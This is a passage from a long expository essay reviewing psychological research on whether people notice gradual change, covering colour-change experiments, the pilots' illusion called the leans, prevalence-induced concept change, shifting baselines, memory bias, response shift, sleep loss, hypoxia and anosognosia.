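The growing error is weaker evidence against a fixed lag than Frey and Whitney take it to be. With a fixed lag, people would see everything a set time late, but they couldn't lag behind the start of the clip, so in clips shorter than the lag the error would grow as well. If the clips were spread evenly between 0 and 40 seconds, a fixed lag of 13 seconds would give a fitted line on which the error grows by about 2.5 degrees for every 10 degrees of change, not far from the measured 3.2. Averaging would also produce a growing error, since the average of a steady change lies halfway along it.

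The next experiment gave people little reason to report an average colour, because the couch stayed on the screen in its final colour for two seconds after it stopped changing, with the question already showing. The bias was stronger than before, with the reported colour moving by only 3.5 degrees for every 10 degrees of actual change. Of the 198 people, 43 said they had noticed a change, and their reports moved by 7.7 degrees for every 10. The other people's reports moved by 1.8 degrees, which was not reliably different from zero.

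People whose answers hardly moved might just have been repeating the first colour they saw. To test this, Frey and Whitney replaced the couch with a boat at the moment of the question, in the colour the couch would have had. A person who was stuck on an old colour, or who answered out of habit, should have given the boat the old colour too. Instead, the reports moved by 8.4 degrees for every 10 degrees of actual change, not reliably different from perfect tracking, and the average error fell from 18 degrees to 6. Even people who said they had noticed no change tracked the boat's colour well. So people could see and report the present colour, and most of the bias was specific to the couch.

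The swap does not rule out one alternative explanation, that participants looked at the couch's colour once and never checked it again. They would then report an old colour for the couch and the right colour for the boat, because a new object makes people look afresh. Frey and Whitney reply that their participants' precise and confident answers suggest they were paying attention, but accept that the sudden swap may have prompted a reassessment. In this version, 53 per cent reported noticing a change in the couch, more than twice as many as before, though some may have meant that it had turned into a boat.

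Which account is right matters for self-monitoring. People who miss a slow change because they have stopped checking can check again, but if the object itself appears closer to its past state than it is, another look may give the same wrong answer.

### Does it help to expect the change?

People were not expecting most of these tasks, and there is some evidence that this made their failures worse. Frey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with faces that slowly changed expression, in which only 15 per cent of people noticed, but detection improved in later trials. They found no such improvement with their own clips. In two versions of one experiment, a total of 132 people watched five clips each and noticed only four slow changes in total, even though the experimenters asked about changes after every clip. However, the experimenters had chosen clips whose slow changes nobody had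 noticed before, and they never told people that some changes would be slow.

Knowing what to expect doesn't seem to remove the bias completely either. Frey and Whitney also tested 12 people in a laboratory, on more than 1,900 trials in all. These people knew the task and that the couch could change, but their reports were still biased towards the earlier colour, by about 2 degrees for every 10. This bias looks smaller than the one online, but the laboratory used a different colour scale, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

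The changes in these experiments all took less than a minute. A person whose eyesight or patience declines over a year has slept several hundred times, has probably heard comments from other people, and may have old photographs or records. These can help the person notice the decline, but the memory of the starting point also has much longer to fade. The experiments show that attentive people can miss a large change in front of them, but not how often people miss slow changes over months.

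### Feeling level in a banked aircraft

Perceiving one's own body is closer to self-monitoring than watching a couch on a screen. In a dangerous illusion that pilots call *the leans*, a pilot flying in cloud, with no visible horizon, can roll slowly into a bank and still feel level.

The inner ear senses rotation through the semicircular canals, small loops filled with fluid. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends sensitive hairs. The canals therefore respond to changes in the speed of rotation and don't directly measure the angle. Flight manuals commonly put the threshold for sensing rotation at about 2 degrees per second per second. Suppose a level aircraft takes two seconds to reach a roll of 1 degree per second, holds that speed for 28 seconds, and stops rolling over two more seconds. It is now banked at 30 degrees, though its acceleration never exceeded a quarter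 of the threshold.

Other organs in the inner ear respond to gravity, but they can't separate it from the forces of the turn. In a well-balanced turn, the combined force presses the pilot straight down into the seat, just as gravity does in level flight. The pilot feels that down is toward the cabin floor, even though the floor has tilted. This is a shared drift, since the pilot's sense of vertical has moved with the aircraft.

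If the pilot then rolls briskly back to level, the canals do register the movement. Because the pilot already felt level, the aircraft now seems banked the other way, and the pilot may lean towards the original bank to feel upright, which gives the illusion its name. As in Hollingworth and Henderson's rotating scene, the quick return feels like the departure because the slow departure went unnoticed. Rolling back until the aircraft feels right would restore the bank, so instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments over this feeling.

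### Reaching in the wrong direction

Experimenters can produce a similar mismatch in how people control their hands. In a 1997 study, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach had people move a pen on a tablet without seeing their hand, while a cursor on a screen showed the movement. They then rotated the cursor's path by 90 degrees relative to the hand's, either all at once or in steps of 10 degrees. People who got the rotation in steps adapted more fully and made larger errors in the opposite direction after it ended.

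Steps of 10 degrees may well be noticeable, so this result is about adaptation more than awareness. Later experimenters have often used a smaller total rotation, around 30 degrees, added a little at a time. Participants commonly report nothing unusual, even though their hand ends up moving in a clearly different direction from the cursor.

The arithmetic of the trailing baseline helps to explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that a person corrects a fifth of each miss on the next reach, and the experimenter adds half a degree of rotation with each reach. The miss settles at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 degrees, however large the total rotation becomes. People's reaches vary by a few degrees anyway, so a miss that small looks like ordinary clumsiness. After 60 reaches the rotation is 30 degrees, but the person still misses by only about 2.5. If the experimenter then removes the rotation, the next reach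 misses by about 28 degrees.

A sudden rotation of 30 degrees makes the first reach miss by 30 degrees, so people can tell that something has happened to the apparatus. They can then deliberately aim to one side, and stop when they learn that the rotation has gone. People who never noticed the rotation have no deliberate correction to stop. Some later experiments have also found that the felt position of the hand shifts towards the cursor, though only by part of the rotation. When this happens, people can't use their sense of where their hand is as an independent check on the movement.

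## Do people notice when their standards of judgement move?

People can perceive a change accurately and still not think of it as a change, because their standard of judgement has moved with it. Psychologists have studied these standards since the 1940s, first with lifted weights and later with colours, political opinions and illness.

### An average that feels neutral

The American psychologist Harry Helson proposed in the 1940s that people judge each stimulus against a weighted average of the stimuli they have met so far, which he called the *adaptation level*. A weight above this level feels heavy, one below it feels light, and one equal to it feels neither heavy nor light. This was probably the first formal account of judgement against a running average.

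The average takes in the stimuli that the person is judging, any background stimuli, and the residue of past experience. Helson averaged their logarithms, so that doubling a weight counts the same at any level. If S, B and R are the typical levels of these three groups and A is the adaptation level, then

log A = p log S + q log B + r log R,

where p, q and r add up to 1.

Suppose someone judges weights of 100, 200 and 400 grams, which have a geometric mean of 200, and has to lift an 800-gram weight before each one. If the three judged weights together count as much as the background weight, and past experience counts for nothing, the adaptation level rises from 200 to 400 grams. The 400-gram weight, which used to feel heavy, now feels neutral. Helson's participants shifted in the same direction, calling the other weights lighter after lifting a heavy one.

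How easily a slow drift goes unnoticed depends on the past-experience term. Suppose a load grows from 100 to 800 grams over many trials. If only recent loads count, the adaptation level follows the load up to 800 grams and the load still feels neutral. If a third of the average stays tied to the original 100 grams, the adaptation level reaches only 400, and the load is twice what feels neutral. The theory doesn't specify how large that share is or how long it stays tied to the same past experience. Experimenters usually estimated the share from the results they wanted to explain, which made the theory hard to refute.

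In 1958 the psychologist S. S. Stevens objected that the people in such experiments might only be using their words differently. Someone who speaks of a large mouse and a small elephant has not confused their sizes. If only their words have shifted, people monitoring themselves could still detect the drift by answering a less relative question, such as how many grams the load weighs, but if their sensations have shifted, that estimate will be wrong too.

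### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category when its members become rare. In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. They pressed a key to label each dot "blue" or "not blue" and got no feedback on their answers.

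At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share then fell in stages to 40, 28, 16 and 6 per cent. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly dots from the middle of the range. Students for whom the share stayed at half judged the last 200 dots just as they had judged the first 200.

Levari and colleagues ran six further experiments:

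| What they changed | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Told people that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | The category "blue" still widened |
| Asked some people to be consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | 91 | It widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots |
| Made blue dots rare suddenly for some people | 37 | It widened about as much as with a gradual change |
| Made blue dots more common | 22 | The category narrowed |
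| Made threatening faces rare | 48 | People saw more of the milder faces as threats |
| Made unethical research proposals rare | 84 | People rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The students in the last experiment played members of a committee that approves research on human volunteers. In one ambiguous proposal, the researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. The share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and the students became stricter about cases like this one. (Whether people relax their own moral standards in small steps is a different question, since these students were judging other people's plans.)

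The modest bonus, 10 dollars each for the five most consistent participants, probably helped a little. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was 15.3 in the bonus group, 22.0 in the group with no special instructions, and 27.8 in the group that was only asked to be consistent. The request alone therefore didn't help and may have made things worse. Each group had only about 23 people.

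The sudden change matters most for drift, because the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 6 per cent in a single step and the boundary still moved. Small steps can't have been responsible, so this is the failure in which the baseline itself moves, as it did for the woman who came to call sixty hours an ordinary working week. Making a change larger or faster would not necessarily protect anyone against it.

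Levari and colleagues measured whether participants' judgements changed but did not ask whether they had noticed. Participants who were trying to be consistent, some of them for money, would presumably have corrected a shift they noticed. Whether a purplish dot is blue has no correct answer, so a person who moves the boundary is inconsistent but not necessarily wrong. Inconsistency is a fault when the category is supposed to stay the same, as it is for a radiologist looking for tumours.

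The experiment with more blue dots is the relevant one for someone whose own performance is getting worse. If its result carries over, a person who makes more and more mistakes should come to count fewer of them as mistakes. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the students were judging dots, not themselves.

### Why the boundary moves

Judging each dot against a running average would produce the shift. If the colours are numbered from 0 for the most purple to 100 for the most blue, and equal numbers of dots come from each half, the average is 50. A dot at 45 is then slightly more purple than average. When only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, the average falls to 28, and the same dot is clearly bluer than average.

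In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a different rule, range-frequency theory, in which a judgement combines a stimulus's position between the lowest and highest values with its rank among all the stimuli. The dot at 45 is always 45 per cent of the way up the range. At first it also outranks 45 per cent of the dots, but once blue dots are rare, it outranks nearly 85 per cent of them. If range and rank count equally, its score rises from 0.45 to about 0.65, and a person who calls everything above 0.5 blue will now call it blue.

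These theories make different predictions if the experimenter also adds even bluer dots. Extending the scale from 100 to 200, with blue dots still at 6 per cent, raises the average only from 28 to 31. But it halves the dot's position in the range and lowers the dot's range-frequency score to about 0.54, so most of the shift disappears. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that a 2022 experiment of this kind by Levari found that widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. This favours Parducci's rule over a plain average.

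Another explanation involves only the last few trials. The previous dot and the previous answer bias the next judgement even when the mix of dots is constant, and these small biases may add up over a long run of purple dots.

Experiments on visual search had found the opposite of Levari's result. When weapons in X-rayed luggage or tumours in scans are rare, people miss more of them, as if their idea of a target had narrowed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the direction depended on whether people learn of their mistakes. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without. In both conditions the share of blue dots dropped abruptly from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback people called more dots blue, and with feedback they called fewer.

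Lyu and colleagues think that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they learn that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so an eyesight test would not have detected that their standard had moved.

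Feedback thus replaces one shift with a different one, which makes people overlook rare targets. Feedback can also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, people who had done the feedback condition first didn't widen the category after the feedback stopped.

Stevens's objection also applies to the dots, since people might just have come to use "blue" to mean "bluer than most". The conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports a test that avoids this problem. After replicating the colour shift in two experiments, the researchers asked people to rate how similar the colours were, without naming any category. These ratings also depended on how common each colour was. This suggests that more changed than people's use of the word, though the abstract gives too little detail to settle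 the matter.

### Do the results hold up?

The colour result has replicated several times, but not always. Lyu and colleagues replicated it online with a different group of people. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler wrote on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a FORRT page that nominates the original study for replication, that he had reproduced the first experiment, apparently from the original data, but that a student of his had failed to replicate it online with new participants. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this failure.

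The evidence about body size is weaker. In 2022, Devine and colleagues had 419 young women judge computer-generated female bodies. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates published studies, repeated the experiment with 201 women in 2024 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

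The group blamed the design of the experiment. The original study put the line between thin and overweight bodies at a body mass index of about 20, but people were most unsure about bodies between 23 and 32. The women who saw more thin bodies therefore saw very few of the bodies on which their judgement was most likely to change. Albrecht and Spektor also cite findings that the effect occurs for women's bodies but not men's, and take this as a sign that social expectations matter. Until someone replicates the result for women with a better design, the contrast with men is uncertain.

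Devine and colleagues also asked the women to judge their own bodies before and after the task, but the researchers' predictions about these self-judgements were wrong. Of these studies, this one comes closest to self-monitoring. It suggests that the standard people use to judge others can move without the standard they use for themselves moving in the same way, although the women spent only an hour looking at pictures and had known their own bodies for years.

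Some people seem to hold on to their standards better than others. In Ammalainen and Eppinger's *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2026), 81 people sorted cartoon shapes and rated how confident they were. Those who had been more confident before the target became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. The study can't show that confidence protected them, because they might have started with a clearer idea of the category, which would make them both confident and consistent.

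### Weather and fish

In laboratory experiments, people's standards move within an hour. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied standards over years in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted, for each county and week, those that contained words about the weather.

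They then compared each week's temperature with the average for the same place and week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed since then and others had cooled, and the change differed between seasons. This variation let the researchers test whether people post less about an unusual temperature if their county has had it for several years. The statistical model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

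Unusually cold weeks in cold seasons prompted more posts about the weather, and so did unusually hot weeks in hot, humid conditions. But the effect faded with repetition. When cold spells 3 °C below the old average had recurred for about five years in a row, they no longer prompted extra posts. Moore and colleagues estimated from the speed of this decline that people judge the weather by what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

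A baseline like this can hide a lot of warming. If it lags four years behind and the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year, the gap between the baseline and the current temperature settles at 0.2 °C, even after 80 years and 4 °C of warming. Moore and colleagues calculated this more carefully using a climate model and a high-emissions scenario. The average year in their twenty-first century was only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years were cooler.

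To test whether people had stopped commenting because the cold no longer bothered them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. The extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. If mood had followed the same running average as the comments, it should have recovered. So people may have still felt the effects of weather they no longer found worth mentioning.

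These results are about what people post, which is only a rough guide to what they think is normal. Someone may know that summers have become hotter but be tired of posting about it. The method also assigns people the weather history of the county they post from, so it treats someone who has just moved from Florida to Minnesota as if she had lived through Minnesota's last eight winters.

A standard can also move when nobody forgets anything. In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Suppose a stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year and a career lasts 30 years. Each scientist will see a loss of about 45 per cent, but after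 three successive careers, 84 per cent of the original stock will have gone.

Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data, because they can record a starting point from before anyone was counting the fish. He told of a colleague's grandfather who fished in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

Papworth and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that Pauly's idea had had few proper tests, and distinguished two ways knowledge of the past could disappear: *generational amnesia*, in which younger people never learn what older people saw, and *personal amnesia*, in which people forget what they saw themselves. The tests begin with biological records, because without evidence of a real change, a disagreement about the past could just mean that older people are mistaken. If the records show a change and older people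 describe the past more accurately than younger people, the knowledge has failed to pass between generations. If people who lived through the change say the past was like the present, they have probably forgotten.

The group asked 50 residents of a village in Yorkshire about common birds now and in the past, and compared the answers with survey records. They found signs of both generational and personal amnesia. Only personal amnesia is a failure of self-monitoring in the strict sense, because someone with generational amnesia, like Pauly's scientist, may remember the start of her career perfectly. A small survey in one village can show that personal amnesia happens, but not how common it is.

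### Remembering an earlier self

Without written records, a person would most naturally use memory as the fixed reference. The short-term visual memory that Frey and colleagues tested was too coarse to serve as a reference for the colour of a cartoon couch, but people might remember something as important as their own opinions more accurately.

Goethals and Reckman tested this in 1973 with American high school students. The students filled in a questionnaire about social issues, including whether schools should bus children to other districts to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student secretly working for the experimenters, who had prepared persuasive arguments against the group's view. Afterwards the students gave their opinion again and tried to recall their earlier answer.

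Many of the students who discussed busing changed their minds, and they recalled their earlier opinion as close to their new one. Students who had originally supported busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. The experimenters had told them that the original answers had been kept and would be checked, so a wish to look consistent is unlikely to explain the errors. Ordinary forgetting is also unlikely to explain them, because students who had taken no part in a discussion recalled their answers accurately.

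The political scientist Gregory Markus found much the same in a 1986 study, using a survey that asked the same Americans for their political opinions in 1973 and again in 1982. The second time, they also had to recall their 1973 answers. On most issues, their 1982 opinions predicted the recalled answers better than their actual 1973 answers did.

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross offered an explanation that covers errors in the other direction as well. He argued that people often work out their past instead of retrieving it. They start from how they are now, and then adjust for how much they think they have changed. In its purest form,

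recalled past = present state − believed change.

People usually assume that their opinions are stable, so they remember their past opinions as being the same as their present ones. When they expect their opinions to have changed, they should remember more change than there was.

Conway and Ross found in 1984 that university students who had taken a course in study skills misremembered how they had rated their skills beforehand. They recalled lower ratings than they had given, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course didn't improve their grades, but by remembering their earlier skills as worse, the students who took it could believe that they had improved.

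If Ross is right, checking oneself against memory can be circular, because what people remember depends on how much they already believe they have changed. Suppose a teacher's patience has fallen from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale. If she believes that patience doesn't change, she remembers a 6 and finds no decline. If she believes that teaching has reduced her patience by three points, she remembers a 9 and finds a larger decline than the real one.

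Real memories are seldom this empty. The students who had no discussion remembered their answers well, and a person may remember particular events that don't fit her theory, such as losing her temper with a class. But the bias in Goethals and Reckman's experiment appeared among the people who had changed, for whom an accurate memory would have been useful.

### When the same rating means something else

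When people rate themselves before and after a treatment, their standards may move between the two ratings. In 1976 Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied attempts to reform organisations, distinguished three kinds of change that can affect such ratings. In alpha change, the state itself changes. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale, so that a 6 stands for a different amount. In gamma change, they redefine what they are rating, as when an employee who took "good teamwork" to mean the absence of arguments comes to think that it requires them.

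George Howard and colleagues encountered the problem a few years later when they evaluated a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. The participants' own ratings suggested that they had become more dogmatic. In interviews, participants explained that the course had made them realise how dogmatic they had been at the start. Howard called this change of standard a *response shift*.

In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz brought the idea of response shift into research on health and quality of life. Their definition covers recalibration, redefinition and a change in priorities, such as when a patient who can no longer work starts to care more about friends. They saw response shift as more than an error. A patient who rates her life as good despite a serious illness may have adapted successfully. Her rating is a true report of how she sees her life, but a poor guide to whether her illness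 has progressed.

Howard's group proposed a simple way to measure recalibration, now known as the *then-test*. After the treatment, people rate their present state, and then rate how they were before the treatment, using their present standard. Suppose a patient rates her fatigue from 0 to 10:

| When she gives the rating | What she rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | Fatigue now | 6 |
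| After treatment | Fatigue now | 6 |
| After treatment | Fatigue before treatment | 3 |

The ordinary comparison gives a change of 6 − 6 = 0. The then-test compares the two ratings she gave after treatment, which puts the rise in her fatigue at 6 − 3 = 3 points. The difference between her two ratings of her earlier fatigue, 3 − 6 = −3, measures the recalibration. She has learned what severe fatigue is like, so she now rates as a 3 what she used to call a 6. The ordinary comparison doesn't show the real change or the recalibration because they cancel out.

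But the then-test relies on her remembering how tired she was, and Ross's theory explains the same three numbers without any change of standard. Her fatigue and her standard may both be unchanged, but if she assumes that the treatment has made her about three points more tired, she will subtract 3 from her present 6 and rate her earlier fatigue as 3. The test would then show a decline that never happened. If instead she assumes that she has stayed the same, she will rate her earlier fatigue as 6, and the test will miss any recalibration that has occurred. Geoffrey Norman made this kind of objection to quality-of-life research in 2003.

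More patients would not resolve this, because the three ratings give only two independent differences and there are three unknowns: the real change, the recalibration and the error in memory. To separate them, a researcher needs another measure of the real change, such as how far the patient can walk, or an outside rater, though even trained raters can drift.

Howard and his colleagues had outside measures for some of their courses, and found that the then-test agreed with them better than the ordinary comparison did. This is good evidence that recalibration occurs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a course works and people expect it to work, a memory built from that expectation will also agree with the outside measure. A course that people expect to work but that doesn't is a better test, and Conway and Ross studied one. Their students recalled their old ratings rather than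 taking a then-test, but their memories implied an improvement that didn't appear in their grades.

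## Do people notice when their own faculties decline?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were healthy and awake. Tiredness, thin air, alcohol or disease can reduce someone's abilities, possibly including the ability to notice the change. Researchers have studied this closely with sleep loss, because they can restrict sleep by measured amounts and restore it afterwards.

### Two weeks of short nights

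Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults under constant supervision in a laboratory. Some spent 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 nights, and others were kept awake for three nights in a row. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) gives more detail on what appears to be the same two-week experiment. Every two hours, the subjects took a ten-minute attention test, and any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

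In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, lapses became more frequent throughout the two weeks. By the end, these people performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose when the short nights began but only a little after that, and the 4-hour group did not feel reliably sleepier than the 6-hour group. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the two weeks raised ratings on a seven-point scale by about one point, while three days without sleep raised them by more than two.

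The number of lapses was roughly proportional to the total time a person had been awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for 18 hours, which exceeds that limit by 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. The two-week total is about 58 hours with four hours in bed and only about 2 with eight. Lapses grew much like the running total in Page's test, with 15.84 hours as the allowance. Sleepiness behaved more like the gap between a drifting state and a trailing baseline, a gap that stops growing.

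Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that their subjects were largely unaware of the growing deficits. Van Dongen put it more strongly in HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* (2003), saying that people "are not subjectively aware of their impairment". Both statements are inferences, because the subjects had rated how sleepy they were, not how well they were performing.

The sleepiness ratings may have been right. Slow brain waves during sleep, a common marker of the need for sleep, also increased at first and then hardly changed. *Sleep debt* reports that a marker of sleepiness in the waking brain did not rise more in people with shorter nights, though only six people per group provided usable recordings. Perhaps the subjects were only a little sleepier, and their attention kept getting worse for some other reason. In that case, they would have been wrong only if they had used their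 sleepiness to judge their attention.

Other experiments have had more mixed results. In *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements* (1997), 16 people who slept about five hours a night for a week grew steadily sleepier and less attentive. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), people who spent three hours in bed each night had more and more lapses over seven days. Those who spent five or seven hours in bed slowed down at first, then seemed to level off.

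### Asking people how they performed

When researchers ask them directly, tired people often say their performance has got worse. Saksvik-Lehouillier, Saksvik and colleagues (2020), in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, had 52 young adults sleep about two hours less than usual for three nights at home. The test was to press a button for every letter that appeared on a screen except X. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their performance at 5.0 before the short nights, 4.1 after the first and 4.0 after the third. They had become faster but less accurate, pressing more often for X.

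These people knew when their short nights had begun, so they may have rated themselves lower because they expected to do badly. Their error was also easy to notice, since the X was on the screen when they pressed the button. Someone whose attention lapses for a second may not notice the lapse.

Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, gave five different tests to a much larger group of people, 182 in all. Half stayed awake the night before, and everyone rated their own performance after each test. In the rested group, 68 per cent of ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 51 per cent in the sleepless group. The sleepless group also did slightly worse on most of the tests, so its lower ratings were correct on average.

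Individuals were much less accurate. The researchers checked whether each person's self-rating fell on the same side of the median as their score. Guessing would be right half the time. Rested people were right 59 per cent of the time, only slightly better than guessing, so there was little accuracy for sleep loss to reduce. Sleepless people were right 55 per cent of the time. But this method compares people with each other, while self-monitoring requires comparing your performance with your own earlier performance. A quick woman who correctly notices that she is slower than yesterday, and rates herself low, counts as wrong if she is still faster than most people.

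People can also rate themselves low because they believe tiredness impairs performance, rather than because they notice a decline. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study of nurses who rated their reactions as worse on night shifts even though they were not much slower. They also cite evidence that how sleepy people feel and how badly they think they are driving predict how badly they drive, so people may judge themselves better in familiar tasks.

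The review's most relevant result on slow decline comes from Boardman and colleagues, who used the same task after one night without sleep and after three nights of shortened sleep. People were less aware of their errors after the short nights, but not after the night without sleep. This fits the idea that a gradual loss is harder to notice, but the study used one task and only three nights of shortened sleep.

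Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, followed people for longer. They kept 17 volunteers away from clocks and daylight and put them on "days" of nearly 43 hours for three weeks. Nine of the volunteers got the equivalent of only 5.6 hours in bed per 24. Between the first week and the third, this group's average reaction time rose from 0.37 to 1.5 seconds, and their alertness ratings fell from 81 to 53 out of 100. They clearly noticed something. Among the eight who had enough time in bed, the average reaction time rose from 0.32 to 0.59 seconds, while alertness hardly moved, from 65 to 63. (A few very long lapses can distort these averages.)

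Felt alertness predicted performance better than any other single measure, but only weakly. Predictions of attention improved when Bermudez and colleagues added body-clock phase, hours since waking and total sleep lost. The attention test also showed volunteers every reaction time, so they had more information about their own slowness than tired people usually get.

Some evidence suggests that sleep loss affects self-monitoring itself. Just after a person makes a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a small brain signal. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which one night without sleep weakened this signal even on easy trials, where people made no more errors than usual. The review *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* reports the same weakening in several kinds of task, but more mixed results for a later signal that researchers link to awareness of the error.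 A weaker signal does not necessarily mean that the person failed to notice the mistake.

### Thin air

In 1875 the French balloonist Gaston Tissandier passed out at around 8,000 metres and woke to find both of his companions dead. He later wrote that he had felt no pain, only a kind of inner joy, while his body and mind weakened too gradually for him to notice.

Lack of oxygen, or *hypoxia*, is the standard example of an impairment that weakens people's ability to check their own thinking along with their other faculties. Philosophers use the case of a pilot who may be hypoxic to ask how far people should trust their own reasoning. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) lists poor judgement, fixation on a single task, weakened willpower and euphoria among the effects at altitudes between about 4,600 and 6,100 metres. A pilot in this state needs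 to put on an oxygen mask at once, but may feel too euphoric to do so.

In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people recognise when they are hypoxic. Their 23 participants, most of them active pilots, had no training in recognising hypoxia. Each breathed through a mask for two 15-minute sessions, first ordinary air and then air with 9 per cent oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of about 6,200 metres. The researchers did not tell them which was which, and asked them to say as soon as they thought they were hypoxic.

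Thirteen of the 23 people reported hypoxia when their oxygen was low, and five reported it when they were breathing ordinary air. Four people reported it in both sessions, so only nine reported it in the low-oxygen session alone. Another nine never reported it.

The participants' breathing felt worse as the low-oxygen session went on. They also rated their concentration lower than in the first session, but those ratings did not keep falling. The people whose breathing felt worst were not reliably the ones whose blood oxygen had dropped most.

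Because the low-oxygen session always came second, some participants may have guessed that it was the real one. Hanakova and colleagues also found no decline in performance on two mental tasks, either because there was none or because practice hid it. The study therefore shows that people can miss a large fall in their oxygen, but not that they missed a decline in their thinking.

The five reports of hypoxia in ordinary air matter because real hypoxia is rare. Suppose a pilot had the same error rates as these participants and became hypoxic on one flight in a thousand. Over a thousand flights, she would raise about 217 false alarms and have only a slightly better than even chance of recognising the one real case. Pilots on ordinary flights surely raise fewer false alarms because, unlike people in an experiment, they are not waiting for hypoxia. But a false alarm involves more than a minute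 in a mask, because the emergency procedure also requires the pilot to descend and land as soon as possible.

Air forces teach pilots to recognise hypoxia by making them hypoxic under supervision. Symptoms vary a lot between people, so each pilot learns her own, such as tingling fingers or blurred vision. According to studies cited by Hanakova and colleagues, only a minority of untrained pilots reliably recognise hypoxia, but the figure can exceed 90 per cent after training. The skill fades, and NATO requires its pilots to repeat the training at least every five years.

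Training may work partly because it lets the pilot compare her current state with one she remembers from a day when an instrument confirmed that she was impaired. Without training, she has to notice a departure from normal, which is difficult if her sense of normal is drifting.

In most hypoxia trials, however, participants switch to thin air all at once, and many have symptoms within minutes. A slow cabin leak can take hours, and Shaw and colleagues think crews probably under-report such cases. Training may therefore help least with slow onset, which people are most likely to miss.

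Accident records can't easily show whether training helps people notice their own decline. Trained people are mostly military aircrew, who have passed strict medical examinations and have oxygen equipment at hand. Untrained people on the same flight may be passengers without any. If the trained group fares better when the cabin loses pressure, the equipment may be the reason.

### Feeling sober on the way down

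Drinkers can usually tell that they are drunk, at least at first. Later in the evening, the feeling can fade faster than the impairment.

In 2012 Weafer and Fillmore gave 20 social drinkers a moderate dose of alcohol and tested them twice in a driving simulator at about the same blood alcohol level, first as it rose and then as it fell. The second time, the drinkers felt less drunk and their hands were steadier, but they were no better at driving or at holding back a response when signaled to stop. Those with the least self-control on the stopping test were more willing to drive, so alcohol may have affected the decision to drive as well as the driving. Cromer and colleagues had found in 2010 that the feeling of intoxication wore off while people's planning and self-control remained impaired.

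This has at least two possible explanations. A drinker may compare himself with how he felt an hour ago, which would be a trailing baseline, or he may judge by how well his hands are working, which really has improved. Either way, he is likely to feel most reassured at the end of the evening, when he has to decide how to get home.

### A self-image that stops updating

Doctors call unawareness of one's own disability *anosognosia*. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word in 1914 for patients who did not acknowledge that one side of their body was paralysed. The condition is also common in Alzheimer's disease, where the decline takes years.

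In 2009 Mograbi, Brown and Morris proposed that many people with Alzheimer's have a *petrified self*, a self-image that stopped updating around the time they fell ill. Healthy people revise their idea of their abilities after each success or failure. A patient who forgets a grandchild's name may notice and be upset, but if she can't form a lasting memory of the failure, it never changes her self-image. When a doctor asks about her memory the following week, she describes it as it was before she fell ill.

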